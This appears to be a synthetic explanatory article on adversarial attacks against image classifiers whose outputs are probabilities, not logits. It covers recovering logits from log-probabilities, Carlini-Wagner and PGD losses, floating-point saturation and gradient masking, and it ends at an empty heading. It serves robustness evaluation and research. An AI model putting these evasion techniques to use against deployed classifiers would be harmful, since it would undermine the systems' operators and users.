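# Adversarial attacks on models that expose only output probabilities rather than logits

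## What a classifier outputs and how attacks use it

An adversarial attack on a classifier searches for a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use such attacks to study how an intruder might fool a system and to measure how robust a model is. Many of the strongest attacks use the model's logits, the raw class scores that a neural network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. But a commercial prediction service may return only probabilities, and some models have no logits of the usual kind, such as networks that end in a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), averages over many networks, and networks that represent each class as a string of bits in an error-correcting code. Anyone attacking such a model has to rewrite the attack, which may weaken it.

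### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, and picks one of m classes. A neural network usually does this in two stages. Its layers first compute one real number per class, the logits z_1 to z_m, which can have any sign and any size. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

Each p_i lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because the softmax preserves order. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006.

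Some models divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, and a low one sharpens them. With T = 5, the same three logits give 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. With T = 0.1, the second class has a probability of about one in ten trillion, and the output barely changes when the input does. This is called saturation, and it considerably hinders attacks that use probabilities.

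### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input x' that is close to a correctly classified input x but receives a wrong label. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early known attacks to 1988 and the demonstration of adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use gradients to generate adversarial examples for linear models and neural networks.

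Whether an altered image counts as close to the original depends on how distance is measured. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can disagree about which of two changes is larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Neither distance matches human perception exactly, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges.

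Testers report robustness in two ways. They can fix a maximum distance ε and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Or they can run the attack until it succeeds and report how far it had to move the input. The gradient-sign attacks below suit a fixed ε, and the Carlini-Wagner attack suits finding the minimum distance.

### Climbing the cross-entropy loss

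An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of a loss, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows as p_y falls.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step up this loss:

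x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the step with a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels with weights of average size a, the step shifts the score by ε·a·n. This shift grows with n while the L-infinity distance stays at ε, so many invisible changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the score. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

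Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size α. After each step it projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written Π, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value:

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇_x L(x_k, y)) )

A targeted version lowers the cross-entropy of the target class instead of raising that of the correct class. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. The conjecture concerns how well PGD maximizes a given loss. It doesn't address whether a different loss would fool the model more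 often. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Neither formula mentions logits. On paper, both attacks run on any model that outputs probabilities and lets the attacker differentiate them.

### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner set out to find the nearest adversarial example, and not merely one within a budget. For an image x and a target class t, their attack looks for the change δ that minimises

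‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target class, and the constant c sets the exchange rate between them. The penalty is a margin loss on the logits:

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )

If the second class is the target in the earlier example with logits 5, 2 and 0, the best rival leads by 3, so f = 3. Gradient descent lowers f by raising the target's logit and lowering the rival's. At f = 0 the two classes tie. Carlini and Wagner set the confidence parameter κ to 0 for their main results. With that setting, f stays at 0 once the target takes the lead, so only the distance term still affects the image, moving it back towards the original until it sits at the boundary between the classes. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target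 leads by κ. The resulting examples lie further from the original but are more likely to fool a second model that was not used in the attack.

Keeping pixels in range is a nuisance for optimisers. Clipping after every step upsets those that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the objective can strand a pixel where its derivative is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel of the altered image as

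x'_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

and optimised over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w_i gives a legal pixel.

If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the target class regardless of distance. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that still yields an adversarial example. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so one image and one target could require 200,000 gradient computations. They also restarted the search from random points near the image, to avoid poor local minima, and rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file. The attack succeeded every time on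 the standard networks they tested. For randomly chosen targets, the average L2 distance was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

This procedure uses the logits only in the function f. The distance and the tanh substitution involve only pixels, and the binary search only checks whether the label has become t. Adapting the attack to a model without logits therefore means finding another f. Carlini and Wagner chose theirs from seven candidates, some of them computed from probabilities. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defines the same margin on whatever class scores a model returns, with an untargeted version that subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the correct class's score. Because the softmax preserves order, a margin on probabilities changes sign at the same inputs as a margin on logits, but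 its size and slope differ. For example, a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so a κ of 20 has no meaning there.

### Levels of access

How much of this an attacker can carry out depends on what the model reveals.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | Exact gradients | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full white-box | Architecture, parameters and all intermediate values of a softmax network | Yes | Yes |
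| Gradients with a probability output | The same knowledge of a model whose class scores exist only as probabilities | Yes | No |
| Probabilities by query | The probability of every class, for each input submitted | No | No |
| A few top scores | Scores for the k leading classes only | No | No |
| Label alone | The predicted class | No | No |

NIST would count the second row as white-box, since the attacker knows everything about the model. It has its own row here because the Carlini-Wagner attack, as published, does not run on such a model. A defender cannot turn a softmax network into such a model by removing the logits from the interface, because an attacker who has the parameters can stop the computation one step earlier and read the logits.

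The remaining rows are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs and reads the outputs. Price, rate limits or fear of discovery may impose a query budget, but some attackers have none. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the parameters but answers any number of queries. Attacks that read scores are called score-based, and those that read only the label are called decision-based. A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient from the outputs or search at random without it.

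Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how attacks perform as a classifier reveals less of its output. They ran targeted attacks on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 0.05. With all the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% and took a median of 49,624. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% and took a median of 2.7 million, more than 200 times as many as with all the probabilities.

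Attacks do not always get harder as the classifier outputs less. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found little work on classifiers that return only a few top scores. They adapted methods designed for the full list of probabilities into a stronger attack for this case, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker who sees the top scores also sees the top label, so the shortfall reflects a lack of good methods rather than a lack of information.

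### Hidden logits and hidden gradients

A prediction service that returns only probabilities withholds both the logits and the gradients, which is probably why the two problems are so often confused. An attacker without logits needs a new loss, while an attacker without gradients needs another way to find the direction that increases the loss. With a Bayesian average whose code is published, only the logits are missing, so the attacker can still compute gradients. If a service returns raw logits by query, the attacker can use the margin f unchanged but cannot differentiate it.

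Gradients can also fail when the attacker has full access to the model. The best-known case is defensive distillation, a training method that its inventors reported cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network on the probability outputs of an earlier network with the same architecture, using a softmax with a high temperature T, and then resets the temperature to 1 for use. Carlini and Wagner traced the attacks' failure to the size of the logits. Because training divides the logits by T, the network learns to make them about T times larger. At T = 100, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. When the temperature returns to 1, logits this large saturate the softmax, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradients and the probabilities of all but the top class to zero.

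The derivative of the cross-entropy −log p_y with respect to the logit z_i is p_i, minus 1 if i is the correct class. For logits of 5, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the derivatives are about −0.054, 0.047 and 0.006. A sign-based attack ignores the gradient's size, so it still takes its usual step when these values are small. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the larger incorrect-class probability to around 10^−130, which a 32-bit floating-point number stores as 0. All three derivatives are then exactly zero, so the attack changes no pixels.

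Distillation did not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which bypasses the softmax by using the logits, succeeded on every distilled network they tried. The average L2 distance rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They also found that an older optimisation attack worked again, still using the probabilities, if they divided the logits by T before the softmax. The same change did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why. Both methods need the logits, so neither is available in this form for a model without them, which may saturate in the same way.

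### What a tester can conclude from a failed attack

Defensive distillation is a form of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless without removing its adversarial examples. Gradient masking is the main reason a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at a certain distance, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the attack did not suit it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model, and changing the loss function where the model requires it. The default settings of published attacks were tuned on ordinary networks, so any change to the architecture can make the attacks less effective. When *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested published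 defences, the first step in most cases was to construct a better loss.

This error is more likely when testing models with unusual outputs. Suppose a tester attacks an ordinary network through its logits and a rival architecture through its probabilities, and the rival has higher robust accuracy. The result reflects both the rival's robustness and the attack strength lost by changing the loss, and the tester cannot separate the two from robust accuracy alone.

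One check for gradient masking is to run attacks that use no gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues treat the opposite result as strong evidence of masking. They recommend comparing results image by image, because an average can hide a few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. However, most gradient-free attacks use the model's confidence scores, so saturated or rounded scores can make them fail too. Carlini and colleagues advise adding an attack that uses only the label, which is far slower but can be accidentally blocked in fewer ways.

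## What probabilities reveal about the logits

An attacker who sees every probability of a softmax network can undo the softmax almost completely. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_i = z_i − log( sum_j exp(z_j) )

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give log-probabilities of −0.055, −3.055 and −5.055. Each log-probability is 5.055 below its logit, so the gaps of 3 and 2 between neighbours are unchanged.

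### The constant that the softmax discards

The 5.055 itself disappears. Logits of 105, 102 and 100 produce the same three probabilities, because adding s to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(s). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe this geometrically: all the logit vectors along one diagonal line map to a single set of probabilities. To pick one point on the line, they use the centred log-ratio transform, which subtracts the average log-probability from each log-probability:

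clr(p)_i = log p_i − (1/m) sum_j log p_j

In the example it returns 2.67, −0.33 and −2.33, which are the original logits minus their mean.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) points out that the missing constant can change from one input to the next. Suppose the last hidden layer computes a vector h(x), and each class has a weight vector that turns h(x) into a logit. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights raises every logit by v·h(x), which depends on the input, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker therefore cannot work out the constant on one image and reuse it on another. They also cannot reproduce an attack that pushes up a single logit, because the gradient of log p_i is ∇z_i − sum_j p_j ∇z_j, not ∇z_i.

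Values reconstructed from probabilities are called pseudo-logits. Log-probabilities can serve as pseudo-logits without centring. Applying the softmax to them returns the original probabilities, so attack software that expects logits can use them unchanged. *Logits vs. log-softmax*, a thread on the PyTorch user forum, makes the equivalent point that taking the log-softmax twice gives the same result as taking it once.

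### Losses built from differences

The Carlini-Wagner margin uses only differences between logits, so an attacker can compute it from log-probabilities:

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} log p_i(x') − log p_t(x'), −κ )

In exact arithmetic, the log-probability margin equals the original f at every input, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is also the same, and the constants κ and c keep their meaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed this margin in *ZOO* for attacks that use only a classifier's output. They called the logarithm "essential" because a well-trained network very often gives one class nearly all the probability.

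If the model divides its logits by a temperature T before the softmax, the log-probability margin is the logit margin divided by T. The binary search over c can compensate for this factor, but a κ of 20 requires a margin of 20T in the original logits.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed a loss that does not depend on scale at all. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

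DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the correct class y leads, and it becomes positive once another class overtakes it. Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences alone, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes them in proportion. Log-probabilities differ from logits only in these two ways, even with an unknown temperature, so the loss comes out the same on either.

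Computing the DLR loss from raw probabilities instead of logits generally changes its value. For logits of 12, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −10/12, or −0.833, if the attacker uses logits or log-probabilities, but −0.99996 if the attacker uses raw probabilities.

The targeted version of the loss divides z_y − z_t by z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change this ratio either, so an attacker can also compute it from log-probabilities. The same is true of any loss that such a shift leaves unchanged.

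### The slope of a probability margin

Without the logarithm, the attacker would be left with p_1 − p_2, which has a very different slope from the logit margin. The derivative of a softmax probability is

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i (1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂z_k = −p_i p_k for k ≠ i

Subtracting the derivatives of p_2 from those of p_1 gives

∂(p_1 − p_2)/∂z_1 = p_1 (1 − p_1 + p_2)

∂(p_1 − p_2)/∂z_2 = −p_2 (1 + p_1 − p_2)

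∂(p_1 − p_2)/∂z_k = −p_k (p_1 − p_2) for every other class k

The derivatives of log p_1 − log p_2 with respect to the three logits are 1, −1 and 0, whatever the probabilities. Logits of 12, 2 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.000006. The margin p_1 − p_2 is then about 0.9999, and log p_1 − log p_2 is 10.

| Margin | Value | Slope in z_1 | Slope in z_2 | Slope in z_3 |
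|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p_1 − log p_2 | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| p_1 − p_2 | 0.9999 | 0.000097 | −0.000091 | −0.000006 |

When the first logit, z_1, is 12, the probability margin is about 10,000 times flatter than the logit margin, but it steepens as the attack proceeds. If z_1 falls to 2, where the top two classes tie, the probability margin's slope in z_1 rises from 0.0001 to 0.47. This makes it hard to choose c in the Carlini-Wagner objective, because a value large enough to move a confidently classified image is thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the attack should be reducing the distance.

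Using the probability margin instead of the log margin changes the direction of the slope much less than its size. Scaled so that the first entry is 1, the slopes of the probability margin are 1, −0.94 and −0.06, close to the 1, −1 and 0 of the log margin, so the difference may hardly affect a sign-based attack.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, relate both margins to the cross-entropy. Write p_max for the largest probability among the wrong classes. The logit margin z_max − z_y is the sum of two cross-entropy terms, −log p_y and log p_max. The gradient of the probability margin combines the gradients of the same two terms, but with unequal weights:

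∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_max ∇(log p_max)

When the network confidently predicts the correct class, the probability of the most likely incorrect class, p_max, is tiny, so the term for that class gets almost no weight. The other term keeps its weight, but its gradient is already close to zero.

### How much survives in floating-point arithmetic

So far we have treated the probabilities as exact, but computers round them to floating-point numbers, which are much closer together near 0 than near 1. A 32-bit number can represent 10^−30 to about seven significant digits, but it cannot distinguish 1 − 10^−9 from 1. As the gap between the largest logit and the others grows, the largest probability therefore rounds to 1 and stops changing long before the small ones round to 0.

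Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid overflow. The top probability is then 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of the exponentials for the other classes. Once s is small enough, 1 + s rounds to 1. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the rounding error and the smallest positive number for four common floating-point formats. If a single rival class accounts for nearly all the remaining probability, taking logarithms of these limits gives the logit margins at which the top probability rounds to 1 and the rival's rounds to 0.

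| Number format | Top probability rounds to 1 at a margin of about | Rival's probability rounds to 0 at a margin of about |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, wide range) | 5.5 | 87 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 9.7 to 16.6 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 87 to 103 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 708 to 744 |

The ranges depend on whether the system supports subnormal numbers, which are extremely small values stored with fewer digits.

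At a logit margin of 20, a 32-bit softmax returns 1 for the top class and 2.06 × 10^−9 for its rival. The log-probability margin is still correct, at 0 − (−20) = 20. But the cross-entropy is exactly 0, and its gradient with respect to the logits is nonzero only in the tiny entries for the wrong classes, which can round to zero during backpropagation.

A targeted attack has the same problem after it succeeds. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), once the network is fully confident in the target class, the cross-entropy approaches zero and the attack cannot improve the example further, whereas an attack on the logits can keep improving it.

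### Reported decimals

Rounding probabilities to a few decimals loses far more information than storing them in 32 bits. For logits of 12, 2 and 0, the probabilities to four decimals are 0.9999, 0.0000 and 0.0000. Because the second probability rounds to zero, its logarithm is −∞, and the attacker cannot compute the margin of 10 between the top two logits or tell which class is the runner-up.

When probabilities are reported to d decimals, a rival class's probability rounds to zero if it falls below half a unit in the last place. This happens above a logit margin of about 2.3d + 0.7, which is 9.9 for four decimals and 14.5 for six. Smaller margins can be recovered only approximately. A reported 0.0001 could correspond to any margin between 8.8 and 9.9, so small changes to the image that keep the margin within that range would not change the reported probability. Some defenders round their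 outputs deliberately for this reason.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples*, studied this masking effect on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until the network labelled it a radio, then continued altering it. Three versions had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, and the network gave all three a confidence of 1. The highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

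In another experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two classes together. The confidence stayed near 0.6 while the images became steadily better at fooling a second network. They attribute this, too, to the limited number of decimal places, but rounding is only part of the explanation. Only the gap between the top two logits can be calculated from those classes' probabilities, even if the probabilities are exact. The log-probabilities of the remaining 998 classes would show how much both logits had increased, if the output had enough digits.

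In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples over 100 attack steps, using an iterated gradient-sign attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40. Confidence reached 100% after a few steps while the top logit kept rising, so the probability masked the later increases. An attacker with unrounded 32-bit probabilities could still enforce a κ of 40 through the rival class's log-probability, but not if the probabilities were rounded to four or even ten decimals.

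### Taking the logarithm safely

The order of operations matters even when an attacker has the code. If the program computes the softmax and then its logarithm, backpropagation multiplies 1/p_2 (from the logarithm) by p_2 (from the softmax), which should give 1. But 1/p_2 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number once the margin passes about 89, and when p_2 rounds to zero, the product is infinity times zero, which a computer records as "not a number".

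Programmers often guard against log 0 by clipping, which replaces any probability below a small ε with ε. Older code from the Keras library, reproduced in the forum thread *how is the categorical crossentropy implemented in keras*, also caps probabilities at 1 − ε. With ε = 10^−7, the rival's probability falls below ε at a margin of about 16. Beyond that point, its logarithm stays at −16.1 and has a derivative of exactly zero. The cap likewise makes the top class's log-probability constant, so the log-probability margin has no gradient and the attack stops. Without clipping, the margin could be computed from 32-bit probabilities up to about 87.

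Adding ε to every probability before taking the logarithm shrinks the gradient more gradually. The derivative of log(p_2 + ε) with respect to z_2 is roughly p_2/(p_2 + ε). At a margin of 20 and with the same ε, this is about 2% of its value without ε. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient could still use it, but the Carlini-Wagner attack would need a much larger c.

A fused log-softmax avoids these problems by never forming the probabilities. With a as the largest logit, it computes

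log p_i = (z_i − a) − log( sum_j exp(z_j − a) )

PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* computes the softmax and its logarithm together. Even at a margin of 200, it returns −200 for the rival in 32-bit arithmetic, and the slope of the margin remains 1. According to its documentation, doing the two operations separately is "slower and numerically unstable". The function takes logits as its input, so it doesn't help with a model that produces probabilities some other way. An attacker who can run such a model's code might switch to 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps a rival's probability above zero up to a margin of about 700.

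### Output functions other than the softmax

The log-ratio identity belongs to the softmax. Other output functions need their own inverse, if they have one.

A sigmoid turns a single logit t into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). It is equivalent to a softmax over the two logits t and 0. Because one of the two is fixed, no constant goes missing, and the attacker recovers the logit itself:

t = log( p / (1 − p) )

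Inverting the sigmoid also works for a network with several separate sigmoids, such as one per bit of an error-correcting code, if the model reports each sigmoid's output. Finite precision limits the inverse more for positive t than for negative t. When t is very negative, p is small, and a 32-bit number stores it accurately down to about t = −87. When t is above about 17, p rounds to 1, and the attacker cannot recover 1 − p because the model does not report it separately.

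Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced to produce probabilities of exactly zero, discards more. It subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

p_i = max( z_i − τ, 0 )

with τ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 0.6, 0.4 and −1 give probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Replacing the −1 with −50 would give the same output, so the third logit is beyond recovery. For classes with positive probability, the raw difference p_i − p_j equals z_i − z_j, and taking logarithms would distort it.

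Once the top logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1, sparsemax gives that class a probability of 1 and all the others 0. Martins and Astudillo derive the matrix of sparsemax's derivatives, and every entry is then zero. This happens in exact arithmetic and at a modest margin, whereas a softmax gradient becomes exactly zero only through rounding. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still read the logits before sparsemax is applied.

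A Bayesian average or an ensemble reports the mean of several networks' probabilities, and the logarithm of that mean is not the mean of the networks' log-probabilities. For example, if one of three networks predicts class 1 in a two-class problem with a logit margin of 10, and the other two predict class 2 with a margin of 2 each, the logit margins average +2 in favour of class 1. But the mean probability of class 1 is only 0.41, so the ensemble predicts class 2, and its log-probability margin for class 1 is −0.35. An attacker who averaged the logits would be attacking a classifier that predicts class 1 instead.

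The log-probability margin of the averaged output is still a valid loss, since it changes sign exactly when the ensemble's label does, but it isn't the margin of any one network's logits. The gradient of log p_i, where p_i is the averaged probability of class i, weights each network in proportion to the probability it gives that class. Some Gaussian-process classifiers have no logits to recover even before averaging, because their output rule, robustmax, gives a fixed high probability to the class with the highest latent value and shares the rest equally among the other classes.

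### Why an exact loss may still fail

The algebra shows that two losses are equal. Experiments are needed to determine whether an optimiser can find an adversarial example by following either loss, since this depends on the network and on how the attack updates the input.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared losses under otherwise identical conditions, with 100 steps of PGD. One CIFAR-10 network, from a defence based on neural level sets, had a robust accuracy of 79.1% against the cross-entropy and 40.1% against the logit margin, a gap that the precision limits would suggest. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero for this defence, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

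At each step, Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the current gap between the top two and multiply by a factor t, chosen to minimise the relative rounding error. If the scaled gap is too large, the softmax saturates, and if it is too small, the scaling shrinks the gradient. For two classes, their formula puts the best scaled gap at about 1.28. The method needs only differences between logits, so it would work on log-probabilities too. An attacker can achieve the same rescaling on the probabilities by raising each to a power below 1 and dividing the results by their sum. This lets an attacker without logits apply the temperature correction Carlini and Wagner used against defensive distillation, provided the small probabilities have not already rounded to zero.

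On another CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison, trained by a method called MMA, the logit margin did slightly worse than the cross-entropy, leaving a robust accuracy of 48.7% rather than 47.7%. A much longer combination of attacks lowered robust accuracy to 39.8%. An attacker who recovered this network's logit margin perfectly and ran the same 100 steps would therefore have missed adversarial examples for about 9% of the test images.

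The raw probability margin can be the better choice despite its flatness. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with several losses on 29 networks whose training included adversarial examples. On every network, the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than the logit margin, the DLR loss or the cross-entropy, though by at most 1.56 percentage points compared with the best of those three. On the ImageNet model Swin-L, for example, robust accuracy was 59.3% with the logit margin and 58.0% with the probability margin.

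Xie and colleagues attribute the probability margin's success to the softmax denominator, which brings every class into the gradient and so gives the attack more directions to search. The conditions also helped. Their attack used only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope did little harm, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, which makes saturation less likely.

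## White-box experiments on networks with a softmax layer

On a network that ends in a softmax, an experimenter can run the same attack on the logits and on the probabilities, using the same weights and images. The softmax preserves order, so the same adversarial examples exist in both runs, and any difference in success comes from the attack rather than from the network's robustness. Models without logits don't allow this comparison, so much of the evidence on what an attacker loses without logits comes from softmax networks.

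### Seven objectives on the same images

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the penalty f in their L2 attack on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, using the same optimiser, number of steps and binary search over c for each. In the table, p_t and z_t are the target's probability and logit, p_max and z_max are the largest values among the other classes, (a)⁺ is the larger of a and 0, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of (a)⁺. The results are for the version of the attack that uses the tanh substitution.

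| Objective | Computed from | Success, random target | Mean L2 distance, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy plus a constant | Probabilities | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2: (p_max − p_t)⁺ | Probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| f3: softplus(p_max − p_t) − log 2 | Probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| f4: (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | Probabilities | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | Probabilities | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
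| f6: (z_max − z_t)⁺ | Logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7: softplus(z_max − z_t) − log 2 | Logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The cleanest comparisons are f2 with f6 and f3 with f7, because the formulas in each pair differ only in whether they use probabilities or logits. In both pairs, replacing probabilities with logits raises success on random targets from 44% to 100%. The mean distance of 3.22 for f2 covers only successful attacks, which were probably on the easier images, so it does not show that f2 is the better objective when it works. All the distances are well above the 1.76 that the finished attack achieved on MNIST, so they are comparable only with each other.

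The size of the gap depends on other details of the attack. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the pixels after every step instead of using the tanh substitution, f2 succeeded on 74% of random targets, but at a mean L2 distance of 15.06, compared with 3.41 for f6. The largest possible distance between two MNIST images is 28, so many of these successes altered the image substantially.

The paper misprints f5 as −log(2p_t − 2), which is the logarithm of a negative number whenever p_t is below 1. The intended formula was probably −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when the target's probability reaches one half. This is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, and anyone who can read p_t can compute it. Attacks using f5 never failed, and their mean distance was only 3% greater than with the logit margin. The seven objectives don't include the log-probability margin, log p_max − log p_t, but it equals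 z_max − z_t, so the results for f6 should carry over to it as long as the probabilities keep enough digits.

### Why one constant does not suit a raw probability

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the constant c. They found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly as an image moves in a straight line towards its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. They report an average gradient of 2^−20, about one millionth, at the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example.

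Suppose, as a simplification, that the penalty falls at a constant slope s as the image moves a distance d. The attack then minimises d² − c·s·d, which gives d = c·s/2. With s = 2^−20 and c = 1, the image moves only about half a millionth of a unit. To move it by 2 units at that slope, c must be about 4 million. Near the boundary, where s is one half, the same c gives the penalty a gradient of about 2 million, while the distance term has a gradient of 4. The distance term then has almost no influence, and the attack overshoots. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10^−10 to 10^10, the average c for f4 was 10^6.

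Taking the logarithm removes most of this variation. The slope of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p_t). Its magnitude falls only from about 1 at the original image to 0.5 when p_t reaches 0.5, so a single value of c can work for the whole search.

The result for f1 is hard to interpret. Carlini and Wagner describe f1 as the cross-entropy and give its gradient as 2^−20, but the cross-entropy of the target class is steep at the start of the attack. The printed formula also has the wrong sign, since minimising it would push the image away from the target. With the sign corrected, f1 would have the same gradient as f5, yet its mean distance was 4.35, compared with 3.58 for f5. At least one of the two formulas probably differs from what they ran. Their explanation does fit f2, f3 and f4, the three objectives that failed, which use raw probabilities.

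The full table covers only MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner report the same ranking on CIFAR-10. Both networks were small, with four convolutional layers, and had no adversarial training. The attack used the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Xie and colleagues instead ran sign-based attacks on adversarially trained networks and found the raw probability margin slightly better than the logit margin. The 44% therefore shows that a flat loss can severely weaken an attack of this kind on a confident network, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

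### Defensive distillation as a controlled case

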